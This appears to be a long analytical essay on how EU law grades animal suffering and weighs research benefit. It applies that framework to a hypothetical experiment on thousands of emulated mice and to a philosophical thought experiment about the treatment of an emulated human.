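The United States Department of Agriculture sorts experiments by whether the animals feel pain or distress and whether researchers relieve it. Its worst category covers experiments in which researchers withhold relief for scientific reasons. Slight and agonising pain can therefore fall into the same category if unrelieved, whereas the European scale separates them.

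### The forecast and the outcome

The grade in an application is a forecast. The European Commission's framework recommends basing it on the highest severity anticipated for any animal in the study. After the procedure, the laboratory grades each animal again by the worst suffering it actually experienced, even if it had recovered by the end. Suppose one mouse in twenty is likely to have violent seizures. The laboratory must forecast a severe procedure, but it may afterwards report nineteen mild cases and one severe one. If staff find an animal dead, they should report severe suffering unless they have good reason to think it died without suffering. The European Commission's *Examples to illustrate the process of severity classification* (2013), produced by the expert group behind the framework, covers the forecast, the daily checks and the final grade.

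Published statistics use the final grades. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) counts 8.08 million uses of animals in the European Union and Norway in 2023, the latest year available. Of these, 3.1 per cent were non-recovery, 51.9 per cent mild, 36.3 per cent moderate and 8.7 per cent severe. The severe share was 10.9 per cent in 2018. In basic research on the nervous system, 88,292 uses were severe in 2023, about one in seven. Among the large categories, the production of antibodies in the abdominal fluid of living mice had the highest share of severe uses, at 95 per cent.

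The share of animal uses graded severe can fall even when the number of severe uses does not. In Spain the share fell from 7.8 per cent in 2024 to 6.2 per cent in 2025, while the number rose slightly, from 69,503 to 69,858, according to the European Animal Research Association's news item *Fish studies drive animal use rise in Spanish research*. The share fell because Spanish laboratories doubled their use of fish, many of them for aquaculture research, which raised the total number of uses.

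### Reading an animal's state

To grade an animal's suffering after an experiment, staff have to infer its state from signs. *Assessing the severity of laparotomy and partial hepatectomy in male rats*, a study of rats after liver surgery, sorts these signs into biochemical markers, physical condition and behaviour.

Laboratories usually record signs of suffering on a score sheet. Before the study begins, the researchers, animal carers and vet agree on a list of features to check, such as weight, coat and posture, and give points for each departure from normal. If the total is high, they treat the animal or kill it. The same sign can mean different things in different animals. According to the European Commission's framework, losing a tenth of its body weight has very different implications for a growing young rat, an adult mouse with a fast-growing tumour and an adult dog. Morton and Griffiths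 proposed a sheet of this kind in 1985. *Evaluation of score parameters for severity assessment of surgery and liver cirrhosis* reports that researchers have still not adequately validated its parameters, individually or in combination.

Observers using a grimace scale score how far features of an animal's face, such as the eyes, ears and whiskers, have changed. Hohlbaum, Corte and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reliability of the Mouse Grimace Scale in C57BL/6JRj Mice* that the mouse version uses five features. Researchers often measure agreement between observers with a coefficient on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. *Agreement and reliability of the Feline Grimace Scale* found coefficients between 0.80 and 0.88 for cat owners, veterinary students, nurses and vets, although observers agreed less about the muzzle and whiskers than about the ears and eyes.

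Results in horses vary much more. *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals*, a review, reports a coefficient of 0.86 in a study of colic and only 0.27 in a study of dental pain. Good agreement in one setting may not carry over to another, which is why Oliver, De Rantere and colleagues (2014), in *Psychometric Assessment of the Rat Grimace Scale*, set out to test the rat version again under more varied conditions. The scales were also designed to measure pain, so a low score would not show that an animal is well. A mouse that freezes at a tone, for example, is frightened but may not be hurt.

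Agreement is weakest in the middle of the severity scale. In *Using photographs for rating severity degrees of clinical appearance in research mice*, Krueger, Boecker and colleagues (2023) asked 97 people to grade eight photographs of mice as showing no, mild, moderate or severe impairment, and compared the answers with grades that two experts had agreed on. On a scale from 1 to 4, the raters gave healthy mice an average of 1.14 and severely affected mice 3.85, close to the experts' 1 and 4. But they gave mild and moderate cases almost the same average, 2.56 and 2.55. Experience with laboratory animals did not affect the ratings.

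Those raters saw only still photographs, and nobody told them which features to look for. Laboratory staff can watch the animal move and check its weight and daily records, so they probably do better. Still, the raters missed the distinction between the two classes that together contain 88 per cent of European uses.

People also disagree even when they know exactly what is wrong with an animal. *Navigating Uncertainties*, a guideline on genetically altered animals, describes a poll of 358 people at scientific meetings in four European countries. Asked how to grade blindness in mice, half said mild, 21 per cent moderate and 13 per cent severe, while 16 per cent thought it did no harm. They disagreed about how much a mouse minds being blind.

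Institutions also grade the same procedure differently, which De Vleeschauwer, Lambaerts and colleagues (2023) blame on overly vague guidance in *Severity Classification of Laboratory Animal Procedures in Two Belgian Academic Institutions*. Two Belgian institutions responded by agreeing on a common list of grades. This should make their grading more consistent, but the grades could still be wrong. More elaborate scoring tools still depend on judgement. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* examines one that adds up harms such as fear and discomfort and shows the result as a colour, but finds it unclear how a reviewer should arrive at the scores.

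### Painless killing

Death does not in itself raise an animal's grade. If experimenters anaesthetise a mouse, operate on it and kill it before it wakes, the procedure is graded "non-recovery". Brønstad and colleagues explain that if experimenters kill a mouse only to take its organs, European law does not count this as a procedure, so no harm-benefit analysis takes place. The Directive does include rules to limit what animals suffer before they die. It regulates how people kill animals, and under it experimenters should avoid designs in which animals die of the treatment, because they may suffer severely first.

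This follows from treating harm as something an animal experiences, since a mouse feels nothing while unconscious or after death. Critics object, as Brønstad and colleagues report, that animals have intrinsic value, so killing one is serious even if it does not suffer. The Directive's recitals also state that animals have intrinsic value, but the grading scale does not account for it. Another objection, which does not depend on intrinsic value, is that a young, healthy mouse that dies under anaesthetic loses whatever pleasant life it would otherwise have had.

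The objections seem right about death but weaker as criticisms of the scale. A grade that combined suffering with loss of life would make it hard to tell whether the animals in a severe experiment had suffered severely or died painlessly. Recording deaths separately and counting them in the harm-benefit analysis would be clearer. Omitting death often makes little practical difference in ordinary animal research, because experimenters eventually kill most laboratory mice whatever the grade. The omission could matter more with emulations, because ending a run may be the most common thing researchers do.

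### What an emulation would reveal

Some of the difficulties of assessing suffering in a living mouse would disappear in an emulated one. A mouse may hide signs of weakness when a person is watching, and drawing its blood to measure a hormone can itself cause stress. Without disturbing an emulated mouse, researchers could read every variable in it, including the firing of each neuron in the amygdala, the simulated heart rate and the level of any hormone in the model. Two assessors who applied the same formula to the same record would get the same score.

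They would still have to choose the formula. There is no accepted rule for how much firing in the amygdala amounts to mild fear, or for whether a given pattern involves any felt fear at all. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, claims that emulation turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of measurement. It cites experiments with three kinds of genetically altered mice as evidence that how a brain becomes more intelligent determines how it suffers. Such experiments can show how a genetic change alters a mouse's behaviour and brain. Applying them to an emulation requires first assuming that the copy feels what a living mouse with the same activity would feel.

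An authority willing to make that assumption could calibrate the readings. Researchers would record the brains of living mice during procedures that vets had graded mild, moderate and severe, find patterns that distinguish the grades, and look for those patterns in the copy. This is probably the most promising method, but it would carry over the weaknesses of the original grades. If vets cannot reliably tell mild from moderate distress in living mice, a formula fitted to their judgements will repeat their errors while appearing more precise. The method would also fail for a model that leaves out the chemical signalling on which fear depends, because the model's activity would have no proper counterpart in a living brain.

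### Speed, resets and damaged minds

Duration affects every grade above non-recovery, but it is not obvious how to measure it for an emulation. If the laboratory runs a copy at 100 times normal speed, the copy experiences half an hour of fear in 18 seconds, and a carer who looked in once a day would miss 100 days of its life between visits. If the copy feels anything, what matters is how long the experience lasts for the copy, so an authority should grade by subjective time and require automatic checks frequent enough for the speed at which the copy runs.

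When a living mouse receives a second shock, the reviewer allows for the possibility that it has got used to the shocks or has come to dread them. Neither can happen to an emulated mouse if researchers restore it to the state saved before the first shock after every trial, so the usual rules on repetition don't fit. After a hundred trials, an assessor who examined the restored copy would find a healthy mouse with no trace of any of them. Each shock may still have hurt, so the grade has to be based on a log of everything the laboratory has run, including what it has erased.

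Suffering is even harder to grade in damaged minds, because any score sheet depends on knowing what is normal for the animal, and a faulty emulation may have no normal state. Genetically altered animals offer a useful precedent. Under Annex VIII, breeding mice with Huntington's disease is a severe procedure even if nobody does anything further to them, because the alteration itself causes severe and persistent impairment. An authority could likewise grade the act of starting a copy whose edited brain is likely to leave it permanently afraid. However, it would need some idea beforehand of what the edit does, which is what the first runs are meant to find out.

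### Harms other than pain

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider what might go wrong when people try to align a human emulation, or make its goals match human values. In their example, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her first states are incoherent and later ones resemble dreaming or psychosis. She thinks clearly only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing. The company then tests her in virtual worlds, tricks her into believing she has escaped, and erases her memory when she makes a choice it dislikes. It also makes her feel fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. One stage of testing lasts about ten million subjective years, but just under two years of ordinary time.

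Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, one of which is inflicting suffering. The company also creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, deceives her, brainwashes her and constantly monitors her thoughts. It confines her, holds back her abilities, takes her work without fair payment and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They add that her unusual mind might be open to "alien harms", forms of suffering that humans can neither undergo nor imagine. A score sheet with a space for unexpected signs would help little with these, since observers can record only the signs they recognise.

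The severity classes would miss most of the harm to Emma, an emulated mind used for office work. The company finds that she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. A reviewer who asked only about pain and distress would call the procedure mild because she feels rested, although the company is repeatedly wiping her memory to get more work out of her.

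The company might answer that it can make up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that businesses would pay for this, since many people prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that have had a good life. They also argue that a later benefit does not cancel a wrong, and that a benefit to one Emma does nothing for another whom the company has already deleted. This last argument rules out averaging across copies in any experiment, because 100 terrified emulated mice are no better off if 9,900 others have a pleasant time.

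Emma's story is a thought experiment, not a prediction. Bradley and Saad stipulate strong scientific evidence that she is conscious, which nobody has for any existing model. Their list also fits an emulated human much better than an emulated mouse, because a mouse has no political views to suppress and no idea of fair pay. An experimenter can still create a mouse for a harmful purpose, confine it and destroy it afterwards. For a mouse, an authority could reasonably keep the severity grade and record the deletions beside it. For a human, it would need to ask separately about deception, memory and control, because all of these could go badly even if the suffering score was low.

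### Grading the 10,000 mice

In the invented experiment, the copies cannot escape the shocks, and the tests that follow last two simulated days. If the shocks are few and weak, the procedure is probably moderate. But the researchers expect some edits to leave a copy with lasting fear, and long-lasting moderate distress is severe by definition. Since the forecast is based on the worst-affected subject, an authority that applied Annex VIII to emulations would have to grade the experiment severe unless the laboratory could reliably prevent such cases or end them early. Stopping those copies at once would lower the grade, because deletion does not count as suffering.

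The grade would be the same for one copy as for 10,000. To show the difference in scale, a reviewer might multiply the number of subjects by the time each spends in distress. If a study puts 40 live mice in distress for two hours each, the total is 80 subject-hours. If 10,000 copies are each in distress for 30 subjective minutes, the total is 5,000 subject-hours, more than 60 times as much. A reviewer who thinks the copies have only a one-in-ten chance of being sentient might reduce this to 500, which is still about six times the figure for the live mice. The two figures would be equal if the chance were 1.6 per cent.

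The discounted figure is misleading in the same way as the expected number of sentient copies, because it averages a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 subject-hours with a nine-in-ten chance of none.

The sum also gives an hour of unease the same weight as an hour of terror. The severity classes cannot supply the missing weights, because they only rank procedures, and Annex VIII does not specify how much worse severe distress is than mild distress. Adding hours across subjects also implies that half an hour of fear in each of 10,000 mice is worse than a month of continuous fear in one. Many people would reject that, and the European scale avoids the issue by grading individuals.

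It is also unclear whether identical copies should be counted separately. Half of the copies are unaltered and start from the same saved state. If they receive the same input and the computer adds no randomness, all 5,000 will go through the same half-hour, with every neuron firing at the same moments. Someone who thinks that identical runs amount to a single experience would count that half-hour once, for a total of about 2,500 hours. Someone who thinks that each run contains its own frightened mouse would keep the total at 5,000 hours. A competent laboratory would vary the conditions, since exact duplicates would add no new information. The copies would then have different experiences, and the higher figure would be easier to defend.

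An authority is most likely to go wrong by assuming that all the copies suffer for the same length of time. If the edit fails in 100 of them and they stay afraid for the full two simulated days, those 100 would account for 4,800 subject-hours, almost as many as the other 9,900 combined. Before approving the experiment, an authority should ask how often the edit is likely to fail in this way and how quickly the laboratory would notice.

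## How expected benefit is judged

Reviewers grade harm on a shared scale of four classes, but they have no similar scale for benefit. The applicant describes what the project should achieve, and the authority decides how likely that is and how much it would matter. In the fear study, the authority has to weigh suffering that starts with the first shock against the benefit of a drug that may never reach patients.

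### What counts as a benefit

Article 5 of the Directive permits experiments for seven purposes, which *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* (Eggel and Grimm, 2018) examines one by one. Researchers may use animals for basic research, and for applied research on disease, bodily functions or the welfare of farm animals. They may also use animals to test the safety of products such as drugs and food, to protect the environment, to preserve species, to train people and to investigate crimes. The list determines which aims an authority may accept, but it doesn't establish how much each aim is worth.

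One project can offer several kinds of benefit. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* compares decision aids, including one that Smith and Boyd published in 1991. Their aid counts scientific, social, economic and educational value. The fear study could show how a mouse's brain stores fear, lead to a treatment, earn money for a drug company and teach a doctoral student to run behavioural tests.

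An authority that gave full credit for all of these benefits would rarely refuse a project. The European Union banned animal tests for cosmetics in 2013, which implies that some products matter too little to justify the harm. Eggel and Grimm ask whether the safety of a 400th sunscreen should count as a benefit. They argue that if it is enough to authorise the use of animals, an authority that treats applicants equally could reject few projects or none.

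The hypothetical experiment on 10,000 emulated mice has a medical aim that fits the Directive's list of purposes. Its backers also want to keep advanced AI under control, but that aim matches none of the practical purposes on the list, because an AI catastrophe is neither a disease nor a fault in a product under test. If the Directive applied to emulations, the laboratory would have to present that part of the work as basic research.

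### Who makes the estimate

Most of the evidence about a project's benefit comes from the people who want to carry it out. For *Approved Ambiguities* (2025), Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues read 44 applications drawn at random from those that Swedish ethics committees decided in 2020. The applicants usually described the benefit more thoroughly than the harm. Only one mentioned how likely the benefit was, claiming "high translational value" without giving an estimate. Several others wrote as though success were certain.

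Some applicants also confused the benefit with the purpose. In the fear study, the purpose is to find out whether the drug reduces freezing, and the main benefit would be a treatment that helps patients. If an applicant gives only the purpose, the committee has to guess how achieving it might lead to the benefit.

The sample is small, and Sweden has since revised its form. But the gap comes partly from the law, since neither the Directive nor the Swedish rules explicitly require applicants to state the likelihood of success. An expert group of the European Commission says evaluators need this information. Without it, a committee can't distinguish a likely modest benefit from an unlikely large one.

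### The argument against forecasting benefit

Eggel and Grimm think applicants should not be asked for better forecasts, because nobody can make them. Their argument begins with the words "may ultimately benefit" in Article 38(2)(d). Those words would be pointless if an outcome could justify harm without any prospect of benefit, so Eggel and Grimm read the outcome and the benefit as a single requirement.

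Taken literally, a requirement that an experiment "may ultimately" bring benefit excludes almost nothing, since no one can prove that an experiment will never help anyone. Reviewers are therefore advised to consider what the benefit is, who will receive it, when, and how likely it is. Eggel and Grimm think this favours projects with a foreseeable use and treats knowledge as a lesser benefit. In one published scoring method, only human health can receive the top score, and economic interests rank equally with knowledge.

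They argue that applicants can't supply what the guidance asks for, partly because the result of an experiment is unknown beforehand. If researchers already knew that a drug would work, the experiment would add no knowledge and would be illegal.

The other reason is that a single experiment is usually a small part of a long process. The cancer drug ipilimumab drew on at least 433 publications over 46 years, and ivacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, on 355 over 47 years. Many of these reported basic research by scientists who could hardly have predicted the drug that followed. The benefit also depends heavily on events outside science. Exubera, an inhaled form of insulin, was effective but failed commercially because patients found the inhaler too big.

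The demand for foreseeable benefit has stopped research. In 2006 the neuroscientist Kevan Martin had to end his work on macaques in Zurich, partly because a ruling found that it had no tangible short-term benefit to society. A year later the government of Bremen declined to renew Andreas Kreiter's licence for macaque research because the research was too far from applications.

Eggel and Grimm propose a "harm-knowledge analysis" instead. An authority would weigh a project's harm against the knowledge it can be expected to yield, and check that its design is good enough to yield that knowledge. Political bodies would decide which fields of research matter enough to justify using animals, drawing on regular reviews of what each field had achieved. Eggel and Grimm allow some exceptions, such as tests on new batches of an approved vaccine, where the result leads almost directly to a safe product.

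Their first reason is weaker than it looks. A committee may be able to estimate how often experiments bring benefits without knowing which ones will, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. The same uncertainty affects knowledge, because a researcher who can't predict the result can't be sure of learning anything important from it. The second reason is much better, because a committee that sees one application can't trace its results through 40 years of other people's work.

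### Whether knowledge is enough

Suppose a laboratory wants to give mice inescapable shocks for weeks to learn which of two receptors stabilises a memory of fear. The design is excellent and the experiment would almost certainly produce knowledge, but nobody can think of a use for it. Many people would refuse to allow the experiment. Jörgensen and colleagues object to the harm-knowledge analysis on similar grounds. They argue that knowledge is as hard to assess in advance as practical benefit, and no more suitable to weigh against harm. They add that even failed projects produce some knowledge.

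*How animal ethics committees make decisions* summarises the principles of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia. Under these principles, an experiment must have an expected net benefit to humans, not just add to knowledge, and must be valuable enough to justify the harm to the animals.

Eggel and Grimm could answer that their proposal does take usefulness into account. They accept that benefits must ultimately justify the use of animals, but want to judge those benefits for a whole field, after the fact. The receptor experiment would go ahead only if a political body had decided that research on fear was important enough.

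This answer works for mild experiments but not for severe ones. A field can be valuable even if a particular experiment in it contributes very little, so approval of the field does not show that weeks of shocks are worth it. Authorities could reasonably accept well-founded knowledge as the benefit of a mild project, but ask for a plausible route to some use before approving a severe one. The Directive allows this, since Article 38(2)(a) already requires them to evaluate "predicted scientific benefits or educational value".

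Grimm has also continued to work on harm-benefit analysis, which he had proposed to replace. In *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, Hajosi and Grimm (2025) call the guidance for reviewers sparse and often incomplete, and assemble a fuller method from the useful parts of existing documents.

### Whether the experiment can answer its question

Both approaches depend on good experimental design, because a badly designed study harms animals without producing reliable knowledge. In the fear study, a researcher who knows which mice received the drug may be quicker to see them as calm. Laboratories prevent this with "blinding", in which the person scoring the behaviour does not know which group an animal belongs to. They also assign animals to groups at random.

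Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, checked whether Swiss authorities had received this kind of information. They read 1,277 applications approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and looked for seven measures against bias. Applicants described random allocation in 13 per cent of applications, a calculation of how many animals they needed in 8 per cent, and blinded assessment in 3 per cent. Applicants described none of the seven measures in 56 per cent.

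The authorities approved these applications without knowing whether the laboratories would randomise their mice, since a laboratory may do so without mentioning it. Applicants did not describe these measures more carefully when the animals were likely to suffer more. Random allocation appeared in 10 per cent of applications in the most severe class and 19 per cent in the mildest, although severity did not explain the overall differences between applications.

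Published papers were only slightly better. Vogt and her colleagues traced 50 papers to the applications behind them, and 23 of the papers described none of the measures. Papers in more prestigious journals tended to describe fewer, so a committee can't take a strong publication record as proof of careful methods.

A simple remedy is to require applicants to describe their measures against bias on the form. They would probably do so, since applicants filled in most of the items that the Swiss form explicitly asked for. Practice has improved in places. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish comparison in which the share of studies that reported randomisation rose from 24 per cent in 2009 to 41 per cent in 2018. But it also cites a 2025 analysis by Townsend and colleagues, who found valid, unbiased designs in as few as 0 to 2.5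 per cent of the animal experiments they sampled from 2022.

### How often animal results reach patients

A sound experiment on mice may still reveal nothing useful about people. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, combined 122 reviews that followed therapies from animals to humans. For 281 of the therapies, at least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment. The table shows how far these therapies had progressed.

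| Field | Therapies | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart, circulation and stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

The fear study falls under mental health, where none of the 16 therapies was approved. That is too few therapies to conclude much. If the true approval rate were 5 per cent, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of seeing no approvals.

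Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent "concordance" between animal and human studies. The figure compares how often the two kinds of study had positive results, not how many animal findings held up in people, so it can be high even if the studies disagree about particular therapies. Positive results became less common as the tests became stricter, falling from 79 per cent of animal studies to 62 per cent of clinical studies and 50 per cent of randomised trials. For nearly a third of the therapies that reached people, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so it can't have been the reason for starting the trial.

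Entwistle and colleagues found 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits. A fifth of the studies led to human trials. Of 83 drugs from these studies, regulators approved three (3.6 per cent) as the first of their kind for the use tested in animals. All 83 came from research that had already led to trials, so the approval rate for all drugs tested on injured rodents is presumably lower.

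The 5 per cent figure doesn't measure how well animals predict people. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026), a review that argues for methods without animals, accepts that a therapy can also fail for lack of funding or because it is hard to manufacture. Ineichen and colleagues add that failed therapies may still improve the understanding of a disease. Their sample could also overstate the success of translation, because researchers may be more likely to review it in fields where some therapies have already reached patients.

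These rates are for therapies, but an authority has to judge projects. The reviews covered 4,443 animal studies and 14 approved therapies, or roughly one approval for every 300 studies. Lindl and colleagues, cited in *Animal to human translation*, provide a closer match. They followed 51 applications to use animals and found very little clinical use within ten years, though that may be too short a period given how long drugs take to develop.

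The record supports Eggel and Grimm's view that a single project seldom leads to a treatment. An authority could also use it to make the forecasts they consider impossible, by starting from the success rate in the applicant's field and asking why this project should do better. The estimate would be rough, but more honest than saying the project "will" produce a cure.

### What an emulation can teach

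Findings from an emulated mouse must hold in living mice before anyone can use them as evidence about people. If half of them did, and 5 per cent of the therapies that worked in living mice won approval, only 2.5 per cent of the therapies that worked in the emulation would become treatments. The estimate of benefit therefore depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the emulation matches the original.

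Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe how researchers might measure an emulation's fidelity. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, and they assume for the sake of argument that a human brain can be emulated. Some of their tests compare neural activity, such as how often neurons fire, how their firing is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others compare behaviour and cognition on tasks such as finding a way through a maze or remembering a figure after a delay.

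Like Zanichelli and colleagues, they find no agreed standard. In their view, even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity. Good results within the purpose a model was built for do not guarantee good results outside it.

The emulated mouse in the invented experiment passed its tests with an unaltered brain, but the laboratory now wants to weaken connections in its amygdala. A model can reproduce normal fear very well and still respond to such a change in a way that no living mouse would. An authority should therefore ask for tests of the mechanism the experiment will alter. The most direct test would be to make a similar change in a few living mice and see whether the emulation predicts the result.

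A reviewer could also check whether the finding is an artifact of the software. Computers simulate a brain in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene point out that overly long steps can make simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not. If the edit reduces fear at one step length but has no effect at a shorter one, the finding probably comes from a fault in the laboratory's program.

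Emulation makes it easier to avoid some bias. A program can assign copies to groups at random and score their freezing without information about which ones received the edit. But all 10,000 copies come from one mouse, so they can show very precisely how the edit affects that mouse's brain but almost nothing about how much mice differ. Ten copies of each of 20 mice would be better evidence of a general effect. Extra copies of the same mouse soon stop adding to the benefit, but each one that can suffer adds to the harm.

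### Fidelity and the risk of suffering

A faithful emulation is more useful, but its faithfulness is also a reason to think it can suffer. Animal research has a similar problem. Scientists study macaque brains because they resemble human ones, but that resemblance also makes it more likely that a macaque's fear is like a person's.

Linssen and Koene expect a sufficiently detailed emulation of a human brain to have sensations and a sense of self, though they acknowledge that there is no agreement on its moral status. Someone who thinks that feeling requires living tissue will disagree, and can consistently claim that an experiment on a perfect copy would be very informative and harm no one. However, a laboratory would contradict itself if it claimed that its emulated mouse was accurate enough to reveal how fear works but too crude for fear to be a concern.

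Usefulness and risk are less closely linked in some experiments than in others. A team studying how a mouse coordinates its legs might leave out most of the circuits for pain and fear and still get a good answer. The team in the invented experiment can't do this, because it is trying to change fear.

Making the model less accurate does not reliably protect it, since a faulty copy might still suffer. Linssen and Koene warn that a crude emulation could develop mental disorders that do not occur in nature. The main benefit of experiments on crude early emulations would be to show researchers how to build better ones. An authority should count that as a benefit only if the laboratory has said in advance which result would make it change the model.

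### Evidence for an averted catastrophe

The backers of the invented experiment claim a one-in-a-million chance that it will decide whether people keep advanced AI under control. A reviewer could begin by asking where the number comes from. For the claim to be true, at least five things have to happen:

- the edit works in the emulated mouse, and something similar works in an emulated human;
- emulated humans exist before the danger from AI has passed or become unstoppable;
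- people use them to control AI, and they are good at it;
- being able to edit their fear makes the difference between success and failure;
- nobody would have found out how to do it in time without this experiment.

None of these has a success rate that anyone can look up, and small errors in each multiply into a very large error in the total. If the backers estimate a one-in-a-million chance but all five of their probabilities are three times too high, the real chance is about one in 240 million. If all five are three times too low, it is about one in 4,000. A reviewer who sees only the one-in-a-million figure can't tell how wide this range is.

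The claim that an experiment on emulated minds will help prevent an AI catastrophe resembles a promise of basic research, because the benefit is distant, depends on many other people, and is nearly impossible to disprove. But basic research has a record that can be checked. Historians of medicine can trace ipilimumab back through 46 years of publications, and Ineichen and colleagues could count how many therapies succeeded. There is no such record of AI catastrophes that earlier experiments prevented. Even if no catastrophe ever happens, that will not show that the experiment helped, because there may have been no danger or something else may have removed it.

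The experiment could also make matters worse. Emulated minds without fear might be reckless, and whoever can edit their fear could use that power to control them for bad ends. Medical research carries a similar risk. Growth hormone looked promising for burns in animals, but in a trial of critically ill adults, 44 per cent of those who received it died, compared with 18 per cent of the others, according to Entwistle and colleagues. Doctors discovered this by comparing two groups of patients, but nobody can run a controlled trial on the survival of humanity.

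Dismissing the claim because its backers can't prove it would be unfair, since conclusive evidence about a catastrophe would come too late to be useful. But a reviewer can still ask for evidence about the steps leading up to it. The laboratory could explain who would act differently if the edit worked, and how. It could show that the edit also works in an emulation of a second mouse before claiming anything about humans. Independent experts, including some who doubt that emulation will help with AI at all, could estimate each of the five probabilities and give their reasons. The laboratory should also explain why it can't get the same information from a model with no capacity for fear.

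Eggel and Grimm's division of labour would be useful here. The authority would judge what the experiment can teach about fear in an emulated mouse, and a political body would decide whether emulation research is a sensible way to reduce the danger from AI. That body would have no better data than the laboratory, but it could hear from more experts and compare emulation with other ways of spending the money. The decision would also no longer rest with the applicants, who could otherwise claim this benefit for every experiment they propose. Until such a body has examined the claim, the authority should count only the knowledge the experiment is likely to produce and a small chance of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder.

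## Replacing, reducing and refining the use of subjects

Before an authority weighs a project's benefit against its harm, it has to ask how much of the harm the laboratory could avoid. Suppose two designs for an experiment would yield the same knowledge, but only one includes pain relief. Even an enormous benefit can't justify choosing the other, because the extra pain would add no knowledge. The 3Rs apply this reasoning to every part of a project. European Union law separates the 3Rs check (Article 38(2)(b)) from the harm-benefit analysis (Article 38(2)(d)). Under recital 11, the 3Rs should follow a strict hierarchy in which methods without animals come first.

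The reasoning is weaker when the gentler design is a little slower or less precise, because the extra harm then brings some benefit. The backers of the invented experiment could use this to refuse pain relief. On their figures the experiment is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, so if pain relief made it 1 per cent less likely to succeed, they would count that as a loss of 80 lives. The same calculation would rule out almost any refinement. But the 1 per cent would be a guess, and pain relief could just as well improve the chance of success, because animals under stress often give distorted data. An authority should ask for evidence that the gentler design would spoil the result before it lets anyone multiply the supposed loss by a very large stake.

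### The search for a replacement

Under Article 4 of the Directive, experimenters must use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. Article 13 prohibits any procedure for which European Union legislation recognises another method of "obtaining the result sought". For a routine safety test, a reviewer can look up whether the law recognises a substitute. The law is unlikely to recognise one for a study of fear, so the authority would apply Article 4 and ask the applicants where they looked for alternatives and why none would do.

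Whether applicants can replace animals in an experiment depends on how they word their research question. Asking how a drug changes freezing behavior in mice requires mice, but asking whether it could calm people might allow tests on human cells or a small trial in volunteers instead. A reviewer can keep the wording from ruling out such alternatives by asking applicants to state their question without naming an animal.

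Researchers also tend to search for alternatives too early for reviewers to influence the search. Mertz, Hetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics*, divide an animal experiment into seven phases and place this search in planning, before review begins. By the time reviewers receive the application, the laboratory may already have the cages, trained staff and a grant for work on mice.

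There is little evidence on how seriously applicants search for alternatives. Muscat's *Summary Report* (2026) describes a forum that the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, held for lay members of research establishments' ethical review bodies. Citing a report by Frances Rawle for Britain's national centre for the 3Rs, Muscat writes that replacement often gets less attention than reduction or refinement, and that opportunities to try alternatives are missed. Some scientists don't know about the newer methods or can't interpret their data. Others worry about funding or a reputation built on one animal model.

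The lay members felt that they could not keep up with every new technique. They thought this was mainly the responsibility of the establishment's information officer and of the applicant, who may have the most to lose from switching to an alternative. These impressions don't show how often a laboratory overlooked an alternative that would have worked.

### Government plans to replace animals

In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, with 28 actions and £75 million in funding. According to Muscat, £30 million will go to a hub for preclinical research, which will promote methods based on human biology. Another £30 million will pay for a centre to coordinate the validation of non-animal methods for regulatory tests, such as those on chemicals. Many people at the forum knew of the strategy, but their review bodies had not yet formally discussed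 it.

The European Commission has been preparing a roadmap for phasing out animal testing of chemicals. According to Muscat's report of February 2026, it was not yet published but was due early that year. A separate European research agenda for 2025 to 2027 includes a commitment to speed up the use of new methods in biomedical research. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration announced in April 2025 that it would phase out animal testing requirements for new drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target. The National Institutes of Health has begun to favour research technologies based on human biology.

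Much of the effort to replace animals goes into tests that regulators require. Replacement is easiest to enforce there, because once a regulator accepts a substitute, companies no longer need the animal test. Academic research, which accounts for about half of British animal use, has no equivalent step. A university studying fear in mice, for example, could comply with every new testing rule and still have no accepted substitute.

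Speakers at the forum presented technologies such as the organ-on-a-chip, in which living cells grow in tiny chambers supplied with nutrients and exposed to mechanical forces like those in the body. Such chips suit research on joints or inflammation better than research on fear, which involves many parts of the brain and a body that can flee or freeze. Supporters of emulation could therefore present emulation as a way to replace animals in experiments where chips cannot.

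### How many animals a study needs

For reduction, an applicant has to justify the number of animals. Suppose untreated mice in the fear study freeze for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of mice in each group is then roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²

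where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference they hope to detect. If the drug cuts freezing by 20 seconds, they need 16 mice per group. If it cuts freezing by 10 seconds, they need 64.

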